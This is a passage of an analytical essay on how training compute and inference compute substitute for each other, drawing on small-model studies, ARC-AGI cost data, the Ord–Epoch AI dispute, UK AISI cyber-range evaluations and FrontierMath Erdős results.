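L is the number of layers, d the width of the attention output and n the length of the text. For Llama 3 8B, with 32 layers of width 4,096, attention doubles the compute per token at a length of about 61,000 tokens. For Llama 3 70B, with 80 layers of width 8,192, this happens at about 107,000 tokens. Very long reasoning therefore takes somewhat more compute for small models than their parameter counts suggest.

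In *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models*, Prucs, Csutora and colleagues (2025) compared 19 open models on mathematics and science. Some models with 1 to 8 billion parameters matched models of more than 30 billion while using less inference compute, even with attention included. But the newer small models also had better training, so their success doesn't show what longer reasoning would have done for an older model of the same size.

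### Two models released together

The gpt-oss models avoid part of this problem because OpenAI released them on the same day. Ruiloba Portilla compared their scores at low and high reasoning effort. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one from additional tokens. On tau2-bench, which tests whether a model can handle customer-service conversations and use the right tools, the smaller model gained more.

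He describes these as gains per token, but his calculation divides the change in score by the change in the logarithm of tokens, so they are gains per tenfold increase in tokens. Each model has only two points on each benchmark, too few to show where the curve bends. A ratio such as 5.15 may also result more from a tiny gain for the smaller model than from a large gain for the other.

As in Hex, the exchange rate is the gain from 1 OOM more training compute divided by the gain from 1 OOM more inference compute, here the tokens the smaller model uses. Suppose 1 OOM more training compute adds 10 points on each of two benchmarks, while 1 OOM more tokens adds 10 points to the smaller model's score on the first and 2 on the second. To match the larger model, the smaller one needs 1 OOM more tokens on the first benchmark and 5 OOM more on the second, provided its gains continue that far.

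Ruiloba Portilla's comparison with a difficulty index suggests that the larger model tends to gain more from extra tokens on harder benchmarks, and the smaller one on easier benchmarks. If a small model gains little from extra tokens on hard tasks, tokens replace training least effectively on those tasks. Snell and colleagues found the same pattern in their MATH experiment. Yet Ruiloba Portilla concludes the opposite, that inference replaces training "most effectively on harder, longer-horizon tasks".

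Even this pair is not a controlled comparison. The larger model used nine times the training compute with 1.4 times the active parameters, which by the 6ND rule implies that it processed about six times as much training data. It also has 117 billion total parameters, compared with 21 billion for the smaller model.

### Controlled experiments

Separating these causes requires researchers to train or test a set of models under matched conditions. Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, had one large model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, answer the same questions with its reasoning mode on and off. They then fine-tuned smaller models of five sizes on one set of answers or the other. These are the average scores on open-ended mathematics:

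| Parameters | Trained on direct answers | Trained on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 17.7 | 22.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 24.1 | 43.7 |
| 3 billion | 39.9 | 55.4 |
| 7 billion | 45.0 | 66.3 |
| 14 billion | 53.6 | 74.7 |

Boizard and colleagues found that direct answers were usually a better choice than reasoning when models were compared at equal compute. A 3-billion-parameter reasoning model slightly outperformed a 14-billion-parameter direct-answer model, but reasoning outputs were 5 to 20 times as long, which increased the compute needed for both fine-tuning and inference. At equal compute, reasoning was competitive only on open-ended tasks, and mainly in models with at least 7 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on direct answers matched a 3-billion-parameter reasoning model while using a fifth as much training compute.

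That training figure seems to cover only the fine-tuning, since pretraining the 7-billion-parameter model on the same data would take more than twice the compute of the smaller one. Pretraining matters most for a training-compute requirement. If both models saw the same data, the 3-billion-parameter reasoning model takes about 0.67 OOM less pretraining compute than the 14-billion-parameter direct-answer model. Its answers are up to 20 times as long, but each token takes about a fifth of the compute, so inference compute rises by at most 0.63 OOM. The exchange rate is therefore below 1 OOM of added inference per OOM of training saved, which is better than for most of the search methods.

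Part of this result comes from the small model's teacher, a 235-billion-parameter model that learned to reason in a far larger training run. A forecast of when a model could first reach a given score would have to include that run's compute as well.

Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, studied how difficulty affects models of different sizes. They tested five reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on simple tasks such as adding a list of numbers. The chance of a correct sum fell roughly exponentially with the length of the list:

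chance of success ≈ e^(−n/v)

Here n is how many numbers the model has to add, and v measures its capability. The value of v was about 26 for the smallest model and 364 for the largest, and it grew roughly as the parameter count to the power 0.69. A model ten times larger could therefore add lists about five times as long. The length of correct answers grew with the problem but hardly varied with model size, so larger models didn't save tokens. (*When2Think* (2026) reports a different pattern in the Olmo-3 family, where the smaller of two models tended to overthink.)

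Laber and colleagues let each model decide how long to reason, so they did not measure an exchange rate. The next table instead uses their formula to estimate roughly how many attempts the smallest model would need to match one answer from the largest. The estimate assumes a perfect checker, independent attempts of equal length, and lists of equal difficulty.

| Numbers to add | Success, 1.5 billion parameters | Success, 70 billion | Attempts by the small model | Compute relative to one large-model answer |
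|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15% | 87% | 13 | 0.3 times |
| 100 | 2.3% | 76% | 62 | 1.3 times |
| 200 | 0.05% | 58% | 1,700 | 36 times |
| 300 | 0.001% | 44% | 50,000 | 1,100 times |

The small model needs less compute than the large one for short lists but far more for long ones, even though only the length of the task changes. The exact figures are tentative, because the full statistical model also allows for a minimum success rate on long lists and the distilled models come from two different base families. But if success falls exponentially with task length, no single exchange rate between training and inference compute applies at every length.

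Reasoning training also uses training compute. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how the value of reasoning training depends on the pretraining before it. They pretrained language models of up to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, taught them to write out possible continuations before moving, and then applied reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. Over the range they tested, each tenfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute added a roughly constant amount to the score, and that amount was larger for models with more pretraining. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern.

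A developer can't make up for weak pretraining simply by adding reasoning training. At small budgets, Shen and colleagues got the best results by using nearly all the compute on pretraining. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% for their 20-million-parameter model. Reinforcement learning mainly improved the first answer. With 16 attempts per puzzle, the larger models gained little from it, and more pretraining often helped more.

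None of these experiments varies both the amount of pretraining and the length of reasoning across many levels, as Jones did for training and search in Hex. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) comes closest. It limited the reasoning of two Qwen models on questions about what people in a story believe. On one benchmark, the 8-billion-parameter model did best with 1,000 tokens and the 32-billion-parameter model with 2,000. Both became less accurate beyond those lengths, so the smaller model could not catch up by reasoning for longer.

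Current commercial models show a similar limit on charts. In *Chartography* (2026), a benchmark of professional chart reading, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 39.5% at its default setting and 45.0% with maximum reasoning. GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna scored only 34.0% and 31.4% with maximum reasoning. When a model misread a value, it often used the extra tokens to reason from the wrong number instead of rechecking the chart. Across all the models tested, moving from about 40% to 45% raised the cost of each attempt severalfold.

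## ARC-AGI puzzles: what high scores cost at first and later

AI companies rarely publish how much computation their models use on each task, so outsiders often have to compare prices instead. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, is useful for this because its organisers list the cost of many results beside the scores.

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the ARC-AGI puzzles in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids, with the same rule turning the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. It may submit two answers, and an answer counts only if every cell is right. The puzzles require no specialist knowledge. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average person solves about 76% of the first version, ARC-AGI-1, and about 60% of ARC-AGI-2. The puzzles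 in ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, are harder because their rules combine more steps.

The example pairs let a solver partly check its guesses. It can write a guessed rule as a program and run it on the examples, and if the program fails on any of them, the guess is wrong. A guess that passes can still be wrong, because several rules may fit the same examples but give different answers on the new grid.

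### One model at two budgets

In December 2024 ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, tested a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these results for 100 puzzles that it does not publish:

| | Cheaper setting | Costlier setting |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
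| Estimated cost per puzzle | $27 | $4,560 |
| Minutes per puzzle | 1.3 | 13.8 |
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |

Both settings used about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the extra compute went into more attempts. ARC Prize could only speculate about how o3 chose among them, and suggested that a second model evaluated them.

Using about 172 times as much compute (2.2 OOM) raised the score by 11.8 percentage points, roughly 5 points per tenfold increase, and halved the share of unsolved puzzles. If that share follows a power law, as it often does with repeated sampling, the exponent is about 0.13, and with each tenfold increase in compute the model solves about a quarter of the remaining puzzles. Two settings and 100 puzzles are too few to confirm a power law.

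The dollar figures are less certain than the token counts, because OpenAI never sold this version of o3. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) records ARC Prize's first estimate, $6,677 for the cheaper setting on a separate set of 400 public puzzles. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the prices of a more expensive OpenAI model, which raised the estimate for the same run tenfold, to $66,772. The estimate for the costlier setting rose from about $3,000 to about $30,000 per puzzle, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*. In December 2025 ARC Prize changed to a price of $80 per million tokens, which gives the figures in the table.

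OpenAI had also trained this version on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how much it contributed to the score.

ARC Prize concluded that GPT-4 could not have achieved these results with more compute, and noted that GPT-4o scored only 5%. That is probably true of scores as high as o3's. However, Vahdati and colleagues list a system by Ryan Greenblatt that reached 50% by having GPT-4o write candidate programs and searching among them. Greenblatt's figure is for public puzzles, on which systems tend to score 10 to 20 points higher than on private ones. Even so, search seems to have closed much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3.

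### From $4,560 to 52 cents

Prices for ARC-AGI-1 fell quickly after that:

| System | Date | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, cheaper setting | December 2024 | 75.7% | $27 |
| o3 preview, costlier setting | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 65.7% | $0.51 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 75% | $0.49 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
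| Gemini 3 Flash | by February 2026 | 84.7% | $0.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | early 2026 | 98% | $0.52 |

The GPT-5 figures come from The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI*, and the Gemini 3 Pro figures come from a forum comment, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025). The blogger thezvi quotes ARC Prize's result for Gemini 3.1 Pro in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. The other figures from 2025 and 2026 come from Vahdati and colleagues.

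Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of the puzzles than o3's costlier setting and cost almost 8,800 times less per puzzle. The cost fell by 3.9 OOM in little more than a year, but 2.2 OOM of that comes from starting at the costlier setting, which used about 170 times the compute of the cheaper one to gain 12 points. Any later model that could gain those points without a thousand attempts would remove the whole 170-fold factor at once. Measured from the cheaper setting, the cost fell about 50-fold.

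GPT-5.2 Pro cost about 1/390 as much as o3. Vahdati and colleagues similarly attribute most of this saving to fewer samples per puzzle and only a little to more efficient reasoning. But fewer samples were enough only because each was more likely to be right, most likely because of better training. If so, developers replaced inference with training, the reverse of the usual trade. The exchange rate between the two is unknown because the companies do not publish how much compute they used to train these models.

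It is fairer to compare costs at the same score. Reaching about 75% cost $27 a puzzle with o3 preview and $0.49 with Gemini 3 Pro eleven months later, a 55-fold fall. (The forum comment puts o3's cost at $200, based on the prices ARC Prize was using at the time, which would make the fall 400-fold.) At a fixed price of about 50 cents a puzzle, the score rose from 66% in August 2025 to 75% in November and 98% early the next year.

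None of these comparisons shows why the price fell. The later models may have had more training compute, better training methods or better data. Their developers may have served them on cheaper hardware or accepted a smaller profit. They may also have trained the models on many similar puzzles. Vahdati and colleagues suspect that synthetic puzzles account for much of the leaderboard progress, though they can't check this for commercial models. If they are right, the price of solving ARC-AGI puzzles fell faster than the price of abstract reasoning in general.

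ARC-AGI-1 has also become too easy to measure the tradeoff between training and inference compute in leading models. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) lists a score of 97.5% for that model at both reasoning levels it tested.

### Search built on top of existing models

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 had more room to rise. Johan Land (2026), in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, combined commercial models, chiefly GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, into a search system that needed no new training:

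1. The models propose up to 29 answers to a puzzle. Some reason in text, some work from images of the grids and some write code.
2. If several early answers agree, the system skips the remaining and more expensive ones.
3. Three judges, which are also language models, each read all the candidates' reasoning side by side and pick a first and second choice.
4. A first choice earns two points and a second choice one. The two answers with the most points are submitted.

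The system scored 72.9% on ARC Prize's non-public puzzles, at $38.99 per puzzle. GPT-5.2 Pro alone scored 54.2%. Land used judges instead of a majority vote because he expected the right answer to be in the minority on puzzles that the models could not already solve. On the public puzzles, the judges got seven more answers right than a majority vote would have, for 13% of the system's total cost. The judges can't choose the right answer when no candidate is correct. In one puzzle that looks like spaceships with coloured particles inside, the rule moves the particles to each ship's nose, and all 29 candidates were wrong.

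Land also lists Gemini 3 Pro on its own at 54.0%, but this is probably another search system's score. Vahdati and colleagues attribute 54%, at about $30 per puzzle, to the company Poetiq, which had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly revise its candidate programs. Google's chief executive said that Gemini 3.1 Pro's 77.1% was more than double Gemini 3 Pro's score, which puts the older model below 39%. If so, Poetiq's revisions added at least 15 points. Land found that revision made his own system worse because the candidates became too alike, so the best use of extra compute on these puzzles is unsettled.

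Newer models soon made this much search unnecessary. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 68.8% at $3.64 per puzzle, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77% at $0.96, about a fortieth of what Land's system cost. Land had assembled his final system in December 2025, so his search brought a score of 73% forward by a few months at most. The extra inference let him, as an independent researcher, reach a level that otherwise required a large company's next round of training.

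Comparing two Google systems comes closer to isolating the effect of inference compute, because the upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think is, according to thezvi, Gemini 3.1 Pro run in a different configuration. On ARC-AGI-2, Deep Think cost $13.62 per puzzle, 14 times as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro, and scored 84.6%, which was 7.6 points higher. That is about 6.6 points per tenfold increase in cost, close to o3's 5 points on the easier ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-1, where Gemini 3.1 Pro had almost no room to improve, Deep Think cost $7.17 per puzzle and scored slightly lower, at 96%.

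These rates probably won't hold as budgets grow. ARC Prize notes on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* that the gains from longer reasoning typically level off. Claude Opus 5, for example, went from 88.3% to 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2 when ARC Prize raised its reasoning level from high to maximum. On a set of 120 puzzles, that is a difference of two or three.

### A network with seven million parameters

Some of the smallest systems rely even more on computation at run time. Vahdati and colleagues report that the Tiny Recursive Model, which Jolicoeur-Martineau published in 2025, solved 45% of ARC-AGI-1 with only 7 million parameters. It is a ten-thousandth of the size of DeepMind's Chinchilla, but it scored nine times as high as GPT-4o did without search. The network applies the same few layers repeatedly, refining its internal representation of the answer each time. This adds computation without adding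 parameters, much as a chain of thought does for a language model.

CompressARC, by Liao and Gu, is smaller still, with 76,000 parameters, and solved between 20% and 34% of the puzzles. It does its learning while working on each puzzle, by looking for a compact description of the grids.

Adjusting weights is normally part of training, but CompressARC does it anew for every puzzle, so the compute this uses counts as inference compute. Vahdati and colleagues found some form of adaptation to the individual puzzle in every system that scored above 70% on ARC-AGI-1, and estimate that it adds 20 to 30 points.

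The Tiny Recursive Model was trained only to solve grid puzzles, and no amount of repetition would enable it to write software or answer a question about history. A language model's training compute also goes toward those abilities, so the comparison doesn't justify cutting a forecast's training requirement ten-thousandfold. The equal-capability curve extends to very small amounts of training for a task this narrow, but a network this small isn't on the curve at all for the broad mixture of work that most forecasts of advanced AI cover.

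This kind of skill may not even extend to harder puzzles in the same format. Another compact network from 2025, the hierarchical model by Wang and colleagues, scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1 but 5% on ARC-AGI-2. The two benchmarks use the same grid format and basic concepts, but the rules average 2.7 steps in ARC-AGI-2, compared with 1.3 in ARC-AGI-1.

### Whether the cost of inference persists

The rapid fall in these prices bears on a dispute between Toby Ord and Epoch AI. Ord set out the economic side of his argument in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). His starting point is that a developer pays for training once, whereas somebody pays for inference at every use. He suggests counting 1 OOM of inference as about 0.7 OOM of pretraining, an exchange rate of 1.4. If developers gain 2 OOM through inference instead of training, each task takes 100 times the compute,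 and the chips they own can run only 1% as many tasks at once. The first systems to match people at a job might then cost more than the people do. (Ord also draws consequences for regulation.)

In a later essay, Ord extended the argument to reinforcement learning by comparing the slopes of OpenAI's two charts of o1's AIME accuracy. A hundredfold increase in thinking time raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that slope, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times the compute to match the gain from 100 times the inference compute. Ord also argues that reinforcement learning works largely by teaching models to make good use of longer answers, so its benefits require more compute each time the model is used. On both charts, steady gains in accuracy require exponentially more compute.

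Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this, including that extra inference often achieves more than the same increase in reinforcement learning. It disputes the figure of 10,000 because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and the charts have few data points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one set of experiments at much smaller scales than o1, an improved reinforcement learning method gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as a standard one.

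Epoch AI's main reply is that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls "very roughly" 5 to 10 times a year. Developers train smaller models to imitate larger ones, teach models to reason more concisely and improve the software and chips that run them. Its example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach roughly 27%, and in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. The number of tokens fell almost ninefold, but each GPT-5.2 token was more expensive, so the cost fell about threefold, which is equivalent to about fivefold over a full year.

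The price of scoring 75% on ARC-AGI fell much faster, by a factor of 55 in eleven months. This supports Epoch AI's claim that prices fall, but the drop is probably unusually large, given that the starting price is uncertain and developers likely trained for the puzzles. FrontierMath seems a safer guide to ordinary progress, though it is one example over eight months.

The same data support Ord's prediction about the first systems to match people. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle. At its cheaper setting, o3 preview scored about as well as the average person but cost five times as much. Its more expensive setting cost 900 times the human price. Eleven months later, Gemini 3 Pro reached a similar score for a tenth of the human price. On these puzzles, then, human-level AI performance cost more than human labour at first, but for less than a year.

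One weakness in Epoch AI's argument is that a fixed score may not represent a fixed capability. Epoch AI itself warns that models trained to imitate larger ones can be brittle and tend to do especially well on benchmarks. The scores in ARC Prize's *Results* illustrate the problem:

| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 87.5% | 42.4% | not listed |
| Grok 4.6 | 87.5% | 67.1% | 2.11% |
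| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 72.9% | 3.26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |

Qwen3.8-27B and Grok 4.6 both match the score of o3's more expensive setting on ARC-AGI-1, but their scores on ARC-AGI-2 are 25 points apart. Someone who tracked only the price of reaching 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 would treat them as equivalent. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash equals the score of Land's search system on ARC-AGI-2 but solves almost nothing on ARC-AGI-3, where the solver has to discover the rules of small interactive games and finish them in few moves.

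The third version also measures how many actions a system takes. ARC Prize explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that this number reflects how much experience of a game the system needs, whereas cost reflects how much computation it uses. A fall in price alone therefore doesn't show whether systems have become quicker to learn an unfamiliar task. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline to carry out its solutions.

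Ord and Epoch AI are largely describing different quantities. Ord is concerned with what it costs to do something for the first time, and Epoch AI with what the same thing costs later. A simple formula connects them. If extra inference multiplies the cost of a task by M, and the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of r each year, the wait until the task is back at the original price is:

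years = log M / log r

With Epoch AI's range for r, costs fall tenfold in 1 to 1.4 years and a hundredfold in 2 to 2.9 years. In the calculation based on Cotra's biological anchors, a user who replaced training with 100 times the inference would pay $36,000 an hour instead of $360. At these rates, the price would fall back to $360 within about three years. If each equal step in capability needs ten times the inference, a user with a constant budget could expect one step every 1 to 1.4 years.

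This assumes that prices keep falling at the same rate. Epoch AI expects that they may not, because a model below some size probably can't have broad abilities, however well its developers train it. Most of the fall also depends on new training, since Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 are new models rather than cheaper versions of o3 and o4-mini. A user who kept the same weights would benefit only from better chips and software and lower profit margins, and would wait longer for an expensive search to become affordable.

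## Cyber-attack tests and unsolved mathematics: larger budgets for a fixed model

In the ARC-AGI tests, o3 preview finished each puzzle within minutes, so the results don't show how far extra inference can take a fixed model on long projects. In 2026 researchers let fixed models work for hours or days on simulated computer networks and open problems in mathematics.

### An attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking control of it requires 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The network has no active defenders. Each run stops at 100 million tokens, counting both what the model reads and what it writes.

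Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to finish, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It finished 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, about two months older, averaged 16. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. The newer Mythos also finished 3 of 10 runs on a second network, Cooling Tower, which no earlier model had completed.

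AISI's *More compute, more capability* notes that no model finished The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress at 100 million, and AISI expects it would have gone further with more. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* describes an AISI chart in which the curve for GPT-4o, an older model, flattens early, while the curves for the newest models climb steeply beyond 1 million tokens.

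With the full 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 got as far as its successor, Mythos Preview, did with fewer. Mythos Preview's average rose gradually to 22 steps, so it must have passed Opus 4.6's 16 at some budget below 100 million tokens.

No such match appears for the complete attack, but ten runs are too few to rule one out. If Opus 4.6 had a 20% chance of finishing each run, it would still fail all ten about one time in nine. Even with a 5% chance, seven runs would give it the same 30% chance of at least one success that Mythos Preview had in a single run. At AISI's figure of about $85 a run, that would cost roughly $600. The improvement between the two versions of Mythos is also uncertain. If both had about a 50% chance of finishing each run, the newer one would still lead by that much about one time in eight.

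### From 2.5 million to 50 million tokens

AISI has more data on its narrow tasks, each of which tests a specific skill. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the success rate rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget went from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less from the larger budgets.

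AISI also converts success rates into a time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long it takes a human expert) that a model completes 80% of the time. The horizon depends heavily on the budget:

| | 2.5 million tokens per task | 50 million tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| One recent model, which AISI doesn't name | about 40 minutes | about 4 hours |
| The current frontier | about 2 hours | about 14 hours |

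The unnamed model with 50 million tokens outperforms the frontier with 2.5 million. If its time horizon grows along a straight line on logarithmic axes, it reaches two hours at about 16 million tokens, six times the frontier's 2.5 million. If the line continues far enough, the model would reach 14 hours at about 400 million tokens, eight times the frontier's 50 million. The 14-hour figure is also an extrapolation, because the longest task in the suite takes 12 hours.

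AISI concludes that newer models turn extra compute into larger gains. The table shows this clearly when the gains are measured in hours, but the ratio between the two horizons grows only from 3 to 3.5. The trend across the past year's models is stronger evidence, because it is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. On that trend, an older model would need a growing multiple of the newer one's tokens as tasks get longer, much as AlphaCode's smaller models did when the target solve rate rose.

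None of these results gives an exchange rate between training and inference FLOP, because the companies have not published the training compute of their closed 2026 models. They have not published parameter counts either, which are needed to convert tokens into inference FLOP.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended AISI's experiments to other fields. They ran three generations each of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, with 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual allowance. Each model could submit up to 999 answers, and in half the runs it was told whether each one was correct.

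Scores kept rising well past the usual budgets on FrontierMath, on the command-line tasks of TerminalBench and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. AISI found that every model levelled off within its usual budget on HealthBench, a medical test. AISI thinks extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code.

Longer tasks also require more tokens, whichever model attempts them. For each of 289 cyber and software tasks, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens, and found that token use grew as a power of human working time, with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. Its examples rise more steeply, from thousands of tokens for a minute's work to millions for an hour's and billions for a week's. With an exponent of 1.0, a 40-hour week should take 2,400 times as many tokens as a minute, which would be millions rather than billions.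 AISI has yet to publish the full analysis, so the exponent is provisional. It seems safe to conclude that token use rises with task length, which means that a model with a fixed budget will fail the longest tasks first, whatever its ability.

### Signs of a minimum level of training

Below some level of training, extra inference should achieve nothing, because the model has no chance of success however it uses its tokens. A success rate that stays flat as the inference budget grows is weaker evidence than it looks that a model is below that level. McFadyen and colleagues point out that a model can also stall because the test limits its turns or because it handles its own notes badly.

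The clearest stall in AISI's data comes from GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download. On the narrow tasks it performed about as well as Opus 4.6, with a budget of either 2.5 million or 50 million tokens. But on The Last Ones, a long chain of such tasks, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stopped advancing, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a plan.

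Another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the same number of tokens. But a 100-million-token run costs an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. For the price of one Opus run, a user could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek. If each attempt had only a 1% chance of finishing, the chance of at least one success would still be about 50%. AISI compared the models at equal token counts, so it didn't test this.

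Starting a task again is often better than continuing. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) studies four agent systems (models that work through a task using software tools) and rates each one at different token budgets by how often its result beats another. The best of ten separate attempts beats a single attempt with odds of 10 to 1, as in the toy game that Jones described, so separate attempts gain 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in tokens. In one long session, every system kept improving from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but by the largest budgets each gained fewer than 400 points per tenfold increase. Once gains fall below that rate, separate attempts are the better use of tokens, provided that something can pick out the best result.

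AISI found a similar turning point in the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost falls at first as the budget per attempt grows. It then rises because the extra tokens mostly prolong runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake.

Starting over won't help a model that always begins with the wrong approach. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that try to improve other models through further training. One agent used 1.8 to 9.2 times as many tokens as a simpler version, which raised scores on the easier benchmarks, though mostly early on. On harder benchmarks, the agent refined its initial strategy and rarely found a better one. This looks like a limit set by training, at least for this kind of agent.

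AISI's newest test shows both possibilities. In December 2026, AISI published results for Zero Energy, a simulated network with stronger defences and no planted route through them. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released that year would succeed. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 of its runs, GPT-6 Astra completed all 11 of its runs that were not interrupted by a technical fault, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol completed none.

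*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the median successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra. The older model therefore matched the newer one for about 2.6 times the money. Individual runs varied by more than that, since GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest cost only about $50. Sol's score of zero doesn't show whether it had stalled or was still making progress when its runs ended. A setup error also gave the two Astra models more access at the start than AISI intended, which made the test easier.

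### Sixty-eight open problems

Mathematics offers a stricter test, because a proof assistant accepts no false proofs. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) collects 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose conjectures whose solution would merit a paper in a leading journal. A model has to prove or disprove each one in the proof assistant Lean. It gets one attempt per problem and stops at $300 or 72 hours of work.

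GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, then gave Astra further attempts, many with larger budgets, and it solved three more problems:

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
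| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that all the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Spending eleven times as much raised the number of problems solved from two to five, or about 4 percentage points per tenfold increase in spending. The successful attempts in the table cost less than $4,600 in total, so about 98% of the money went to failed attempts.

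The slope is only a rough guide. Epoch AI varied the setup between attempts and tried some problems more often than others, and one more solution would change the gain by a third. The starting point is also unclear. Astra had no published price at the time, so the software calculated its spending at Sol's prices, which were about half of Astra's own. Attempts that stopped at "$300" had really spent $545 to $572. With that larger budget, Astra also solved problem 1, for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom later removed it from the score.

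Solving each of the three additional problems took more than $300 in a single attempt, which suggests that longer attempts helped more than repeated short ones. Astra failed all 172 attempts on 56 other problems, an average of about three attempts per problem. A model with a 20% chance of success on each attempt would fail three times in a row about half the time.

The scores alone don't show that the other four models are worse. A model with a 3% chance on every problem would score zero about one time in eight. The repeated attempts are more informative because they show that Astra's ability was concentrated on particular problems. It solved problems 74 and 126 in all ten attempts, always for less than $300, whereas the other four models failed all eight of their attempts at them.

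Sol had more tokens available than Astra used to solve problem 74. At Sol's prices, each of Astra's six solutions would have cost roughly $25 to $145, while Sol spent its full budget of $300, two to twelve times as much, without finding one. But Sol tried only once. If each of the four older models had a 10% chance per attempt on the two problems, all eight attempts would fail 43% of the time, and a few dozen more would probably produce a solution. The results show that the older models were much less likely to succeed than Astra, though their chance may not be zero.

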